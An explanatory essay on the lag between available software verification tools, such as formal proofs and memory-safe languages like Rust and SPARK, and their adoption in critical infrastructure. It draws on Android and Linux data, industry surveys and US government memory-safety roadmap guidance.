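# The delay between available software verification tools and their use in critical infrastructure

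## What verification tools offer and how their adoption is timed

Software verification means checking a program against a statement of what it should do. The strictest form is formal verification, in which an engineer proves mathematically that the program meets a written specification and a machine checks the proof. Less demanding tools rule out certain kinds of faults. The best known are memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go, Java and SPARK (a subset of Ada), whose rules keep a program from reading or writing memory it should not. Many of these tools have worked for years, some for decades, yet most power, water, transport and communications systems run without them. The adoption lag is the time from a tool's first working demonstration to its use in a stated share of systems in operation.

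Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger public safety or the economy, such as power, water, transport, hospitals and telecommunications. Much of it depends on operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the controller that opens a valve in a water plant. A plant that runs day and night cannot easily stop for an update. According to the essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, organizations with strict uptime requirements can be very slow to accept even critical security patches, let alone entirely new code.

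AI has made the lag more important. Attackers already use AI. The same essay mentions an espionage campaign that a Chinese state-sponsored group probably ran with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. But AI can also write proofs and translate old code into safer languages. Advocates of provable safety, who want important systems to carry machine-checked proofs of their behavior, hope that AI will supply verified software before AI-enabled attacks are widespread. Defenders would then have a head start, defined as how long affordable verification is available before a dangerous capability is widely accessible (it is negative if the capability comes first). A two-year head start would be of little use to a water company that needs ten years to install the verified software.

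### Four levels of guarantee

Take a controller that receives messages over a network and copies each one into a buffer, a reserved area of memory, 64 bytes long. In the language C, two lines do the work:

```c
char buffer[64];
memcpy(buffer, message.data, message.length);
```

The sender sets the length. If it is 200, the copy runs 136 bytes past the end of the 64-byte buffer and overwrites whatever is there, which may include the address of the code that the processor will run next. An attacker who picks those bytes carefully can take full control of the controller, even if only one line of code among millions is faulty. This is a buffer overflow, the classic memory fault. *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* (Watson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) reports that memory faults have accounted for around two thirds of critical vulnerabilities for over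 two decades, in systems from Windows and Android to VxWorks and FreeRTOS, which run inside embedded equipment.

Testing gives the weakest guarantee. An engineer who sends messages of 10, 40 and 64 bytes and sees the right result knows only that the program handled those three messages correctly. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs, would soon produce a message longer than 64 bytes and expose this bug. But an overflow that occurs only under a rare combination of settings can go undetected through years of fuzzing, and Watson and colleagues observe that the rate of memory vulnerabilities has stayed roughly constant for two decades despite fuzzing. Vendors also add defenses that act while the program runs, such as placing data at random addresses. These make an attack harder but don't rule it out, because attackers can sometimes guess or steal the secret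 the defense depends on.

A memory-safe language prevents the overflow itself. In ordinary Rust, the same copy checks the length against the size of the buffer, and a 200-byte message stops the program before any byte is written outside the buffer. The attacker can no longer take over the machine but can still halt it with a single message, which may be serious enough for a pump controller. The protection also has gaps, since Rust allows blocks of "unsafe" code in which the programmer is responsible for some of the rules, and the runtime systems that execute Java, JavaScript and Python are often written in C and C++. CHERI, a processor design, detects invalid memory accesses in hardware, so existing C code can gain similar protection.

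Proving that a program cannot crash also rules out the halt. The engineer has to show that the copy stays within 64 bytes for every possible message. No such proof exists for the two lines above, because they can copy more than 64 bytes. If the engineer adds a test that skips the copy when the length exceeds 64, the proof succeeds. SPARK's tools support this kind of proof, and tools such as Frama-C support it for C. The proof guarantees that the program won't crash but not that it does its job, since a controller that discarded every message would also never crash.

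Proving that a program meets a full specification closes that gap. Here the specification might require that if the length is at most 64, the buffer ends up holding exactly the bytes of the message, in order, and that if the length is greater, the buffer stays unchanged and the program reports an error. A program proved to meet this specification cannot overflow the buffer, halt on a long message, drop a valid one or scramble its contents.

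Proof effort rises steeply at this level. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correct translation, took 6 person-years of proof work, and that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took 20. It also argues, from limited data, that proof effort grows with the square of code size. At that rate, a system of 100,000 lines, ten times the size of seL4, would take a hundred times the work, or 2,000 person-years. These figures are for proofs that people wrote by hand.

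### What a proof leaves unproved

Even a full proof depends on things that nobody has proved, starting with the specification. The specification above has no clause about who sent the message, so a controller that meets it will accept a well-formed command to open the wrong valve from anyone on the network. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that reports 10 specification bugs in real-world libraries, including an Amazon encryption library.

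The proof also assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the processor behaves as its manual describes, and that the physical environment matches the engineer's assumptions (for example, that a pressure sensor reads the true pressure). If a verified copying routine shares memory with an unverified driver, an overflow in the driver can overwrite the routine's data. CompCert covers only the translation from C to machine code, so a memory fault in the C source remains even after a perfect translation. A proof about existing C code is strictly about a mathematical model of that code. The C standard is written in ordinary prose and leaves some behavior undefined, so two compilers can legitimately turn the same source code into programs that behave differently.

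Proofs can still reduce what an operator has to trust from a million lines of code to a few pages of specification, a small checker and the hardware.

### Production, product and installation

An engineer who finishes a verified version of the message-reading code has completed only the production stage, which does not yet make any water plant safer. A vendor still has to build the component into something it sells (the product stage), and operators then have to get that product into working equipment (the installation stage).

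The obstacles differ from stage to stage. In production, they have mostly been money and scarce skill. Watson and colleagues cite a 2024 industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of code would cost about $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. AI has since made proofs and rewrites much cheaper, but this does not directly help with the later stages. A vendor wants a drop-in replacement with the same interface as the old component, so that the surrounding software need not change. The vendor also needs staff who can maintain the proof, since every new feature may break it. Installation depends on the owners of all the copies of a system now in use, old and new. Some of that equipment cannot accept patches, and known vulnerabilities can stay in it for years.

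This division has a precedent in *A Conceptual Framework for Software Technology Transition* (Fowler and Levine, 1993), which splits the life of a software technology into research and development, new product development, and adoption and implementation. Fowler and Levine worked at the Software Engineering Institute, a center that the US Department of Defense funds to improve software practice. They pointed out that a technology in everyday use has passed at least twice between communities that have little contact with one another, and they thought closer cooperation among the three could shorten what was "normally a 20-year process." The 1999 paper *What Next?* gives a rule of thumb for the early part of this process, which is that research ideas in computing need about ten years to reach products, and successful products need another five or ten to become a large industry.

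### Redwine and Riddle's estimate

The 20-year figure goes back to Redwine and Riddle's *Software Technology Maturation* (1985), the most cited attempt to measure such delays. They collected case histories of software technologies, most of them from the 1960s and 1970s, and dated each one's passage through six phases. The technologies included broad fields (formal verification, compiler construction, knowledge-based systems, software metrics, and software engineering principles as a whole) and single concepts such as structured programming and abstract data types. There were also methods and official standards, among them a US Air Force regulation on software, and finished packages such as Unix and the programming system Smalltalk-80.

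| Phase | What happens | What ends the phase |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Researchers explore ideas | A key idea or a clear statement of the problem |
| Concept formulation | Ideas circulate; partial solutions appear | A seminal paper or a demonstration |
| Development and extension | First trials; the approach grows toward a general solution | A usable tool |
| Internal enhancement and exploration | The developers apply the tool to real problems of their own | Use by outsiders |
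| External enhancement and exploration | A broader group does the same | Substantial evidence of value, or commercial support |
| Popularization | Use spreads | Milestones at 40% and 70% of the community |

*Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1998) quotes the study's main finding, that a technology needs "on the order of 15 to 20 years" before it is ready for popularization. The fastest case took 11 years, the slowest 23, and the mean was 17. Once developed, technologies took an average of 7.5 years to become widely available. *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (Locklear, 2019) describes those 7.5 years as ending at popularization, which would make them the later part of the 17. If so, even instant development would have cut the average delay by only a little over half.

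Redwine and Riddle focused more on the causes of delay than on its average length. They thought a push for wide use was close to pointless without a clearly recognized need, committed managers, training, and reports of good experience elsewhere. Adoption slowed when costs were high, contracts gave suppliers no reason to change, or practitioners felt threatened. It went faster when a customer wrote the technology into its contracts, or when the technology was a small extension of something people already used.

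### Where the clock starts

The same history can yield very different lags, and later readers of the 1985 study disagree about where its measurements start. Pfleeger counts the 11, 17 and 23 years from concept formulation, while Locklear counts them from basic research. The two starting points could be a decade or more apart. Pfleeger's reading seems likelier, because Locklear also describes the study's general observations as running from concept formulation onward.

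Software architecture, the study of how large programs fit together from parts, gives an idea of the size of the effect because dates have been published for every phase. *Revisiting Abstractions for Software Architecture and Tools to Support Them* (Shaw, Klein and Ross, 2025) applies the six phases to the field and dates its popularization from 2008. The lag is at least 29 years when measured from the 1970s research that the field built on. It is 19 years from the start of concept formation in 1989, which fits the old estimate, and 12 years from 1996, when developers began to use the ideas in their own designs.

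For formal verification, estimates of the lag vary even more, and the lag has not ended. Measured from the start of research in the 1960s and 1970s, it has passed fifty years. Measured from 2009, when the seL4 team completed its proof, it is 17 years. Someone who starts from the first affordable tool, and thinks that AI-written proofs made verification affordable in 2026, would say that the lag has barely begun. The research date is mainly of interest to historians and funders of science, while the affordable-tool date is useful for measuring how long operators take to adopt tools they can afford. The date of the first working demonstration falls between the two, and people can usually agree on it.

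### What the sample can and cannot show

The 1985 cases are good evidence that long delays were normal across very different kinds of technology, but weak evidence for any particular length of delay. Redwine and Riddle said that they had too few cases to establish a typical path, and that predicting one technology's timeline from those of others would be difficult if not impossible. Pfleeger adds that they used "technology" loosely, treating an Air Force regulation and an operating system as comparable.

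Of the 14 cases whose status Locklear lists, only six had reached popularization by 1985, among them compiler construction (1975), structured programming (1976) and Unix (1982). If the 17-year mean rests on those six, it leaves out the slow ones. Formal verification had not reached popularization by then. It was in the fifth phase, already in use outside the groups that had developed it. Based on the average of 7.5 years, it should have been widely available by about 1993. But in 1998 Pfleeger wrote that software engineers had no consensus on what counted as a formal method, even though the British Ministry of Defence was by then requiring such methods for safety-critical systems.

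For infrastructure, the largest gap in Redwine and Riddle's scale is at its far end. The milestones are shares of a technical community, so they track adoption by people who build software and give little information about machines in the field. Even after seventy percent of engineers have adopted a technique, an older controller may keep running its original code until somebody replaces it.

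## Memory-safe languages in Android, Linux and industrial equipment

Programmers have had Ada, a safer alternative to C for low-level work, since the 1980s. The US Department of Defense sponsored the language, and its first standard dates from 1983. An Ada program checks each array index as it runs, which prevents buffer overflows. Ada still let programmers release memory by hand and then use it again by mistake. SPARK, which researchers at the University of Southampton designed in the late 1980s, prevented this by leaving pointers out of the language, and its tools could check a program without running it.

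Outside defense, aerospace and rail, few people adopted either language. The Department of Defense required Ada for some years but dropped the rule in 1997. Most developers of operating systems and controllers stayed with C. Java, which appeared in 1995, was also memory-safe, but it was unsuitable for kernels and motor controllers because its garbage collector, a routine that looks for unused memory, may pause the program while it works.

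Rust reached version 1.0 in May 2015 and needs no garbage collector. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that could use the memory after its owner has released it. The delay is more than 40 years if measured from Ada, but 2015 is a fairer starting point for teams that need flexible use of memory without garbage-collection pauses.

### Android since 2019

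Google's Android team began to steer new code toward memory-safe languages around 2019. That year, memory faults made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities (Google, 2024) and numbered 223 (The Hacker News, 2025). Google reported 85 memory faults in 2022, or 35% of vulnerabilities. By 2024 the share was down to 24%, and Google projected 36 memory faults for the whole year from the 27 it had counted by September. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory faults also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the falling share does not merely reflect an increase in other kinds of flaws.

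The mix of languages in new code changed more gradually. Android 13, released in 2022, was the first version with more than half of its new code in memory-safe languages, counting Java and Kotlin. In the low-level parts, where the choice is between Rust and C or C++, C++ stayed far ahead until 2022. Vander Stoep counts the lines Google's own developers added, minus those they deleted, and finds that Android gained about as much Rust as C++ in 2024 and slightly more Rust in the first three quarters of 2025, six years after the change of policy.

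Google has found one memory fault in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. One fault is too few to estimate a rate precisely, and researchers have had less time to search the Rust code. But even if Google had missed 99 of every 100 Rust faults, the density would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the C and C++ figure.

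The same data help assess whether code in Rust's "unsafe" blocks is as faulty as C, as some programmers suspect. These blocks contain about 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines. If they had as many memory faults per line as C and C++ code, those lines alone would contain about 200.

The one known fault was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a component that reads image files. Google fixed it before any public release, and Android's hardened memory allocator would have kept attackers from exploiting it. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers found memory faults in Rust's own core and standard libraries, including some that ordinary safe code can trigger. Most Rust programs rely on these libraries, so Rust's memory-safety guarantee depends on the unsafe code inside them being correct.

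Google also found that Rust saved time. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the same developers worked in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, though nobody assigned tasks to languages at random. If the savings are real, they gave Google a reason to keep using Rust even if nobody would pay for better security.

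### How a codebase loses faults without a rewrite

Memory faults in Android fell even though Google did not rewrite it and most of its code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google's explanation is that fuzzers, reviewers and outside researchers keep finding faults, and engineers fix them. If they find about the same fraction of the remaining faults every year, the number left in any batch of code halves at regular intervals. The total stays high only because new code keeps adding faults.

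If the average fault survives for λ years, a fraction e^(−t/λ) of the original faults remains after t years. Google's simulation uses a λ of 2.5 years, so e^(−2), or 13.5%, of the faults remain after five years. Five-year-old code therefore has 7.4 times fewer faults per line than new code, which matches the factor given by the lifetimes Google observed in Android and in Chromium, the basis of its browser. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) found longer lifetimes in open-source software, which give a factor of 3.4. Half of the faults are gone after about 1.7 years with Google's lifetimes and about 2.8 years with the longer ones.

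Suppose a product has 1,000 memory faults with a half-life of two years. Engineers remove about 290 in a year, and new C code adds about as many, so the total stays about the same. The table compares this case with three alternatives.

| Policy | Now | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write all new code in C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
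| Rewrite half the old code safely, keep writing new code in C | 500 | 750 | 875 | 938 | 984 |
| Leave old code alone, write half of new code safely | 1,000 | 750 | 625 | 563 | 516 |
| Leave old code alone, write all new code safely | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 125 | 31 |

Rewriting old code in a memory-safe language halves the faults at once, but the number soon rises again if the vendor keeps writing new code in C. A vendor that leaves its old code alone and writes all new code in a memory-safe language has fewer faults after about 14 months than one that does the rewrite. The oldest code gains less from a rewrite because most of its faults have usually been fixed already.

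No large company can switch to memory-safe languages all at once, so Google's simulation spreads the change over ten years, in a codebase that doubles in size every six years. The amount of memory-unsafe code keeps growing in the simulation, but the number of memory faults still drops steeply by the end because most of the unsafe code is old by then.

Android's record fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Google was also making its remaining C and C++ code safer in those years, which it suggests may be why the real decline was steeper than the simulated one. The counts also include only faults that somebody found and reported.

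### Rust in the Linux kernel

Google could set a policy for Android, but no company can order the maintainers of Linux to change languages. Linux is the kernel used in Android, most servers and a good deal of industrial equipment, and it has hundreds of maintainers who each look after a part of it. Developers began to discuss Rust drivers seriously in 2020, and Miguel Ojeda, who leads the Rust for Linux project, posted a full proposal in April 2021. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, accepted basic Rust support into version 6.1 at the end of 2022, explicitly as an experiment that the maintainers could remove if it went badly.

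Much of the dispute that followed was about who would maintain the code connecting Rust to C. A Rust driver calls the kernel's C functions through bindings, thin layers of code that specify in Rust how each C function must be used. When a maintainer changes a C function, someone has to fix its binding. In August 2024 Wedson Almeida Filho, one of the leaders of the kernel's Rust project, resigned over what he called "nontechnical nonsense." In January 2025 Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the code that lets devices access memory directly, rejected Rust bindings to it, arguing that a kernel in two languages would be harder to maintain. Torvalds replied in February that maintainers could keep Rust out of their own code but could not stop others from writing Rust code that used it.

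The maintainers ended the Rust experiment at their summit in December 2025. Ojeda wrote in the patch *rust: conclude the Rust experiment* (2025) that "Rust is here to stay," but warned that it did not yet work with every processor type and compiler. Phones with Android 16 were already shipping with a Rust module in their kernels, according to *Leading items* (2025) on LWN, a news site for Linux developers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, told the summit that Rust drivers were proving far safer than C ones. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, expected to stop accepting new graphics drivers in C in about a year, but thought that the core of the kernel should not depend on Rust for another year or two.

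Rust still made up less than half of one percent of the Linux kernel's code in version 6.19, released in February 2026. That version had about 19.2 million lines of C and 89,000 lines of Rust, excluding blanks and comments. C had grown by about 181,000 lines since the previous version. Rust had grown by about 53,000, mostly because the kernel imported syn, an existing library that processes Rust source code. By a broader count, the whole kernel had passed 43 million lines by version 7.2, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026).

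Linux as a whole is therefore still close to the first row of the table. Its maintainers have accepted Rust, but most new code is in C, and new memory faults appear almost as often as before. Graphics may become the first large part of the kernel where this stops. Even there, Rust won't prevent logic errors. *Linus Torvalds, creador de Linux, advierte sobre los límites de Rust* (Campos Ortiz, 2026) reports this warning from Torvalds, who also accepts Rust's advantages over C.

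Rust support in the Linux kernel reaches users later than developers. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, enabled Rust in its kernel only in late 2025. According to the Linux Plumbers Conference slides *Rust for Linux* (2025), the change will reach Debian's next stable release, and users of the current one will have an optional way to get it. Debian usually releases a stable version every two years, most recently in 2025, so most of its users will probably wait until about 2027, five years after Torvalds accepted the first Rust code.

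### Controllers and other embedded equipment

Data on industrial equipment are scarcer. The most recent come from a survey by VDC, a market-research firm, of more than 500 people who make decisions about embedded software, such as the software inside cars, medical devices and factory controllers. AdaCore, which sells tools for Ada, SPARK and Rust, published the results. *Memory-Safe Languages Offer Protection for Devices and TCO* (Rommel and Mandell, 2026) reports that 6.8% of current projects use Rust and that 14% of respondents expect to use it in three years. Ada's use has doubled in the two decades VDC has tracked it, while C's has declined from its peak.

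About 93% of these projects contain no Rust, eleven years after Rust 1.0 was released. Some of them use Ada, Java or Python, so the share that relies on C and C++ alone is smaller. The 14% forecast may be unreliable, because engineers' plans are often delayed and the publisher has an interest in the result.

The survey's respondents described 69% of Ada projects as ahead of schedule, against 15% of C projects, but teams that choose Ada probably differ from C teams in their industry, budget and experience, so the language may not explain the whole gap. Customers reported nine defects a year in a typical Rust or C project and six in a typical Ada project. These counts include defects of every kind, so they don't contradict Google's finding about memory faults. They do suggest that Rust is unlikely to cut an equipment maker's total number of bugs by anything close to a factor of a thousand.

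An equipment maker also controls less of its own code than Google does. In the survey, conventionally written in-house software makes up less than a third of the code in finished products. The rest comes from sources such as outside suppliers and AI tools, so a company that moves all its engineers to Rust may change only a minority of the code it ships. More than 70% of projects must also follow a process standard for safety-critical work, such as IEC 61508 for industrial equipment. These standards may require a compiler to be formally qualified before engineers can rely on it. Rust had no compiler qualified for IEC 61508 until 2023, so companies that needed one have had eight fewer years to use Rust than companies that did not.

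The installation problem is clearest in Linux-based equipment. Power plants and railways can run the same Linux system for 10, 20 or even 50 years, but the kernel's ordinary long-term support has never lasted more than six. The Civil Infrastructure Platform, an industrial project launched in 2016, supports selected kernels for at least ten years. According to *Leading items*, a team of five reviews over 1,000 patches a month to decide which fixes to carry back into old kernels. The project supports five kernel versions, 4.4, 4.19, 5.10, 6.1 and 6.12, and the first three predate Rust support in Linux. Version 5.10 dates from December 2020, so its ten years of support run to the end of 2030. Equipment on that kernel will keep running C even if developers write Rust drivers in the meantime.

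Writing new code in memory-safe languages would also help less here than it did in Android. Google adds code so fast that most of Android's memory faults are new, and writing new code safely prevents most of them. The firmware of a pump controller may change very little from year to year. Most of its memory faults are old, and writing a new feature in Rust doesn't remove them. They are fixed only if somebody looks for them, and far fewer people search pump firmware than search Android or Chrome. If faults had a half-life of ten years instead of two, a vendor that started with 1,000 faults and wrote all its new code safely would still have 500 after a decade, instead of 31.

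After a vendor fixes a fault, the fix still has to reach the device, and even phones miss some fixes. The Hacker News' *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (2026) describes a November 2026 bulletin with 216 flaws of all kinds, including a buffer overflow that could let an attacker run code on a phone without any action by its user. Phone makers and carriers send out the fixes on their own schedules. The article also quotes a researcher who found that one malformed text message could crash a phone's calling software and cut off an emergency call. According to the researcher, phones with Android 12 and 13 run the same faulty code but don't get the fix that newer versions do.

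Controllers are harder to update than phones. Rommel and Mandell put the average life of an embedded device in the field at seven years and note that operators often don't know exactly which devices they own. A controller that nobody updates keeps all 1,000 of its original faults. At the two-year half-life, the vendor will have fixed 875 of them in its current version after six years, and an attacker can work out where they were by comparing the two versions. AI tools that find faults faster would help equipment that receives updates, but they would also increase the risk to equipment that doesn't.

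### The case for a memory-safety standard

Google had reasons to adopt Rust in Android even without customer demand, because it writes most of the system's core, has to issue monthly fixes for it, and saves engineering time on every change that it doesn't have to undo. A water company that buys a controller can't see how the manufacturer wrote the firmware, but it suffers the damage if an attacker gets in. Watson and colleagues call this a likely market failure. A vendor that adopts memory safety bears the expense immediately and has to take engineers away from features that customers request, while the losses from memory faults come later and fall mostly on other people. Customers might pay for safer products if they could recognize them, but at present they can't.

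In 2025, Watson and colleagues proposed writing a memory safety standard, beginning with a common vocabulary. Buyers have no widely accepted way to put "strong memory safety" into a contract. US agencies asked manufacturers to publish memory safety roadmaps by January 2026, but the roadmaps are hard to compare without agreed terms. The proposed standard would define memory safety by results, so a vendor could comply with Rust or with C on CHERI hardware. It would rank weaker defenses on lower tiers, treat new systems separately from existing code, and come with guidance on matters such as how much unsafe Rust is acceptable. Regulators, insurers and courts could then refer to it. Watson and colleagues imagine one rule that would require strong memory safety in all networking equipment, and in all systems that interact with the physical world, shipped after 2034.

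A definition of memory safety would probably help, but the lack of one may not be the main obstacle. Android and Linux both adopted memory-safe languages without one, and a water company that can specify memory safety still has to be willing to pay for it. Some of the 21 authors also develop CHERI and would benefit from a standard that doesn't favor memory-safe languages. Still, a standard could do the most good in industrial equipment, because the buyers carry much of the risk and know little about the code.

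Even with such measures, the paper estimates that adoption will take "likely multiple decades." In its candidate timeline, nearly all newly deployed security-critical systems have strong memory safety by 2037, and other new systems follow during the next decade. By then, only small pools of long-lived devices in security-critical use still lack it. Hamed Okhravi of MIT Lincoln Laboratory also estimates that adoption will take decades in MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point* (2025), but he isn't an independent source because he is one of the paper's 21 authors. He would start with the most critical parts. In a fighter jet, the flight-control and weapons-handling software might be memory-safe within about five years, and less critical parts would follow.

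These are expert judgments rather than projections from data, and they predate the cheap AI rewrites of 2026. Faster rewriting could make new products memory-safe sooner, but a controller installed in a power plant in 2030 with C firmware and a 20-year working life could still be running that firmware in 2050.

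## Government memory safety roadmaps and the January 2026 deadline

Buyers of industrial equipment have few ways to demand memory safety, so several governments have put pressure on manufacturers. Between 2022 and 2025, US agencies moved from giving general advice about programming languages to asking manufacturers for written plans by January 2026, though the request had no legal force. The European Union passed a binding law, but it leaves the choice of language to the manufacturer.

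### From general advice to written plans

The National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency that also advises on computer security, announced the first guidance on November 10, 2022 (NSA, 2022). In the revised text, *Software Memory Safety* (NSA, 2023), the agency recommends memory-safe languages "when possible" and gives nine examples, including Java, Rust and Ada. It sets no deadline and doesn't ask for a plan. It also admits that a mature software operation can't easily change languages, because its programmers will work more slowly for a while and make beginners' mistakes. Hiring people who already know the new language doesn't fully solve this, since they still have to learn the existing code and what the product does.

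In December 2023, eight agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand went further and asked manufacturers to publish memory safety roadmaps, which are plans for removing memory faults from their products. Their guide, *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), is part of Secure by Design, a campaign led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that urges manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security. The guide lists six elements of a roadmap. The right-hand column of the table below gives invented examples for a maker of pump controllers.

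| Element | What the agencies want to see | What a maker of pump controllers might write |
|---|---|---|
| Phases | Stages with dates and outcomes | "We will choose a language by June and finish a pilot component by December." |
| New code | The date after which all new code will be in a memory-safe language | "From 2027, we will write all new firmware in Rust or SPARK." |
| Training | Time for developers to learn the language and its tools | "Forty engineers will retrain in the first year." |
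| Outside code | A plan for libraries that other people wrote in C or C++ | "We will replace our supplier's network library by 2029." |
| Transparency | Regular updates, perhaps quarterly or twice a year | "We will report progress every January and July." |
| Vulnerability records | The type of coding error behind every published vulnerability | "We will label each memory fault as one." |

The date for new code matters most for fast-growing products such as Android. A maker of pump controllers would gain more from choosing well which old code to replace first. The agencies suggest starting with code that handles network messages, passwords or encryption keys.

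The agencies wanted the chief executive or another business executive to sign the roadmap. They reasoned that memory safety is a matter of business strategy, and that a programming team can't decide on its own to spend a year on retraining instead of new features.

The guide recommends starting with small new projects, then replacing self-contained components one at a time and running the old and new versions side by side until their outputs agree. It doesn't call for complete rewrites. If a team can't change an old program at all, it can put a wrapper written in a memory-safe language around the program to check every input first. With the 64-byte buffer described earlier, the wrapper would reject a 200-byte message before it reached the C code.

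The agencies were more cautious about operational technology. They noted that fewer memory-safe languages are available for small devices, and that manufacturers would need evidence of performance, reliability and predictable timing before adopting one. They expected the transition to take years even for ordinary software.

### The White House report and the open-source survey

On February 26, 2024, the White House published a report on memory safety, *Back to the Building Blocks*. Its two aims, according to the White House's *ONCD Rallies Industry, Academia, and Civil Society to Join Effort* (2024), were to reduce the range of weaknesses that attackers can use and to find better ways of measuring software security. Its recommendations went beyond programming languages to include memory-safe hardware and formal methods, according to Black's summary in *Reliability in Building Blocks for Secure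 Software*.

The White House (2024) noted that the congressional appropriations committees had required a briefing on memory safety in their 2023 spending legislation, and that Senators Gary Peters and Ron Wyden were working on their own bills. The report imposed no duties on manufacturers.

Four months later, CISA and agencies from the US, Australia and Canada measured how much memory-unsafe code was in widely used open-source software. CISA's *Exploring Memory Safety in Critical Open Source Projects* (2024) started with a list of important projects from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, and counted the lines in each language for the 172 projects whose public code the agencies found. Ninety of these projects (52%) contained some memory-unsafe code, and 55% of the 315 million total lines were in memory-unsafe languages.

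The first percentage counts any project with even a little memory-unsafe code, and one of the 90 has only six lines of C, all in a test file. The second percentage depends heavily on Linux. Four of the ten largest projects are versions of the Linux kernel, and together they contain about 96 million of the 174 million memory-unsafe lines. Counting only the main version would reduce the unsafe share from 55% to about 43%.

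The survey's figures for individual projects are more relevant to infrastructure. Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, is 84% memory-unsafe code, and Mbed TLS, an encryption library that many such devices use, is 73%. The survey predicts that memory-unsafe languages will remain in use where speed matters and memory is limited, especially in embedded equipment.

They also examined the dependencies of three projects written in memory-safe languages. Home Assistant, a home-automation program, has 1.8 million lines of its own code, none in a memory-unsafe language, but its 44 dependencies add about 44,000 lines of memory-unsafe code. This explains why the roadmap guide asks for a plan for outside code.

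The survey covered only open-source code. Most controller firmware is proprietary, so outsiders can't count its lines. A published roadmap might be the only information a water company gets about that firmware.

### What manufacturers were asked to publish

The January 2026 deadline comes from *Product Security Bad Practices*, which CISA and the FBI published in October 2024. It lists practices that the agencies considered exceptionally risky for products used in critical infrastructure. The first item is about memory safety and treats new and existing products differently.

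The agencies objected to using C, C++ and other memory-unsafe languages for new product lines wherever a manufacturer could readily use a safe one, but they set no deadline for this. For existing products in memory-unsafe languages, they wrote that having no published roadmap by January 1, 2026 "is dangerous and significantly elevates risk to national security." The roadmap had to prioritize removing memory faults from the most exposed code, such as network-facing or encryption code. Manufacturers should also show that the plan would substantially reduce memory faults and that they were making a reasonable effort to follow it.

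The agencies wanted a plan by January 2026, so a manufacturer could meet the deadline without replacing any C code. The guidance was also voluntary. It stated that it "imposes no requirement" and set no penalty for ignoring it.

Products with an announced end of support before January 1, 2030 were exempt. Vendors therefore don't have to plan for software they will soon stop supporting, but operators may keep the equipment much longer. For example, if a vendor announces that support for a controller will end in December 2029, it needs no roadmap for that product. A unit sold in 2027 that stays in the field for an average seven years will run until 2034, with no fixes for its memory faults in the last four years.

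The agencies revised the guidance in January 2025 after receiving 78 public comments. CISA (2025) again described it as voluntary. CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) moved the deadline one day earlier, to the end of 2025, and kept the exemption. It also explicitly applied the guidance to software in operational technology and embedded systems, whereas the first version had named only on-premises software and cloud services.

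The January revision also gives less support to vendors planning to run their old C code on hardware that prevents memory faults, such as CHERI processors. The October version accepted such hardware as an alternative to a memory-safe language. The revision recommends memory-safe languages for new product lines and presents hardware protection mainly as a way to limit risk in the short term.

### Objections and the agencies' reply

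In *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*, Livesay (2025) called the guide controversial and reported that stakeholders saw it as a possible first step toward legal liability for software makers. A court might then treat a missing roadmap as evidence of negligence, even though the agencies had said publishing one was voluntary.

A mandate would also favor companies that have already migrated. Google's roadmap could simply describe what its Android team does now. A small controller maker with twenty years of C code would have to pay for training and tools, and perhaps for a new safety certificate. A tight deadline could also push it into a risky rewrite. Old firmware often contains small corrections for rare conditions, such as a sensor that sticks in cold weather, and a programmer who doesn't know their purpose may leave them out when translating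 the code.

In the 2025 revision, the agencies acknowledged that migrating to memory-safe languages takes significant time and resources. They suggested writing new components in those languages, adding compiler or hardware protections to the old code, and later rewriting parts of the riskiest components, such as encryption code. Android's record supports this approach, at least for software that changes quickly.

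NSA and CISA returned to memory safety on June 24, 2025, with joint guidance on adopting memory-safe languages (NSA, 2025). CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls these languages the most comprehensive protection against memory faults. But the agencies also accepted that some uses of other languages "remain practical necessities" (quoted in ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*), with old systems and outside libraries as the main examples. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA and CISA Urge Adoption of Memory Safe Languages for Safety*, the agencies acknowledged concerns about speed and about combining safe with unsafe code, but considered them surmountable.

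The agencies have a weaker answer to the concern that migration would put some manufacturers at a competitive disadvantage. In their 2023 guide, they argued that migration would recover some of its cost because developers would spend less time on urgent fixes. That is plausible for Google, which has to fix Android every month. But a controller maker that seldom issues updates has less to save, and the guidance offered it neither money nor extra time. Its disadvantage is modest while the roadmaps are voluntary, but a legal duty to migrate by a certain date would make it much larger.

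### After the deadline

The deadline has passed, but CISA has not published a count of the roadmaps, and it never set up a register where manufacturers had to file them. There is also no list of all the products that needed a roadmap, so even a careful search of company websites would not give a compliance rate.

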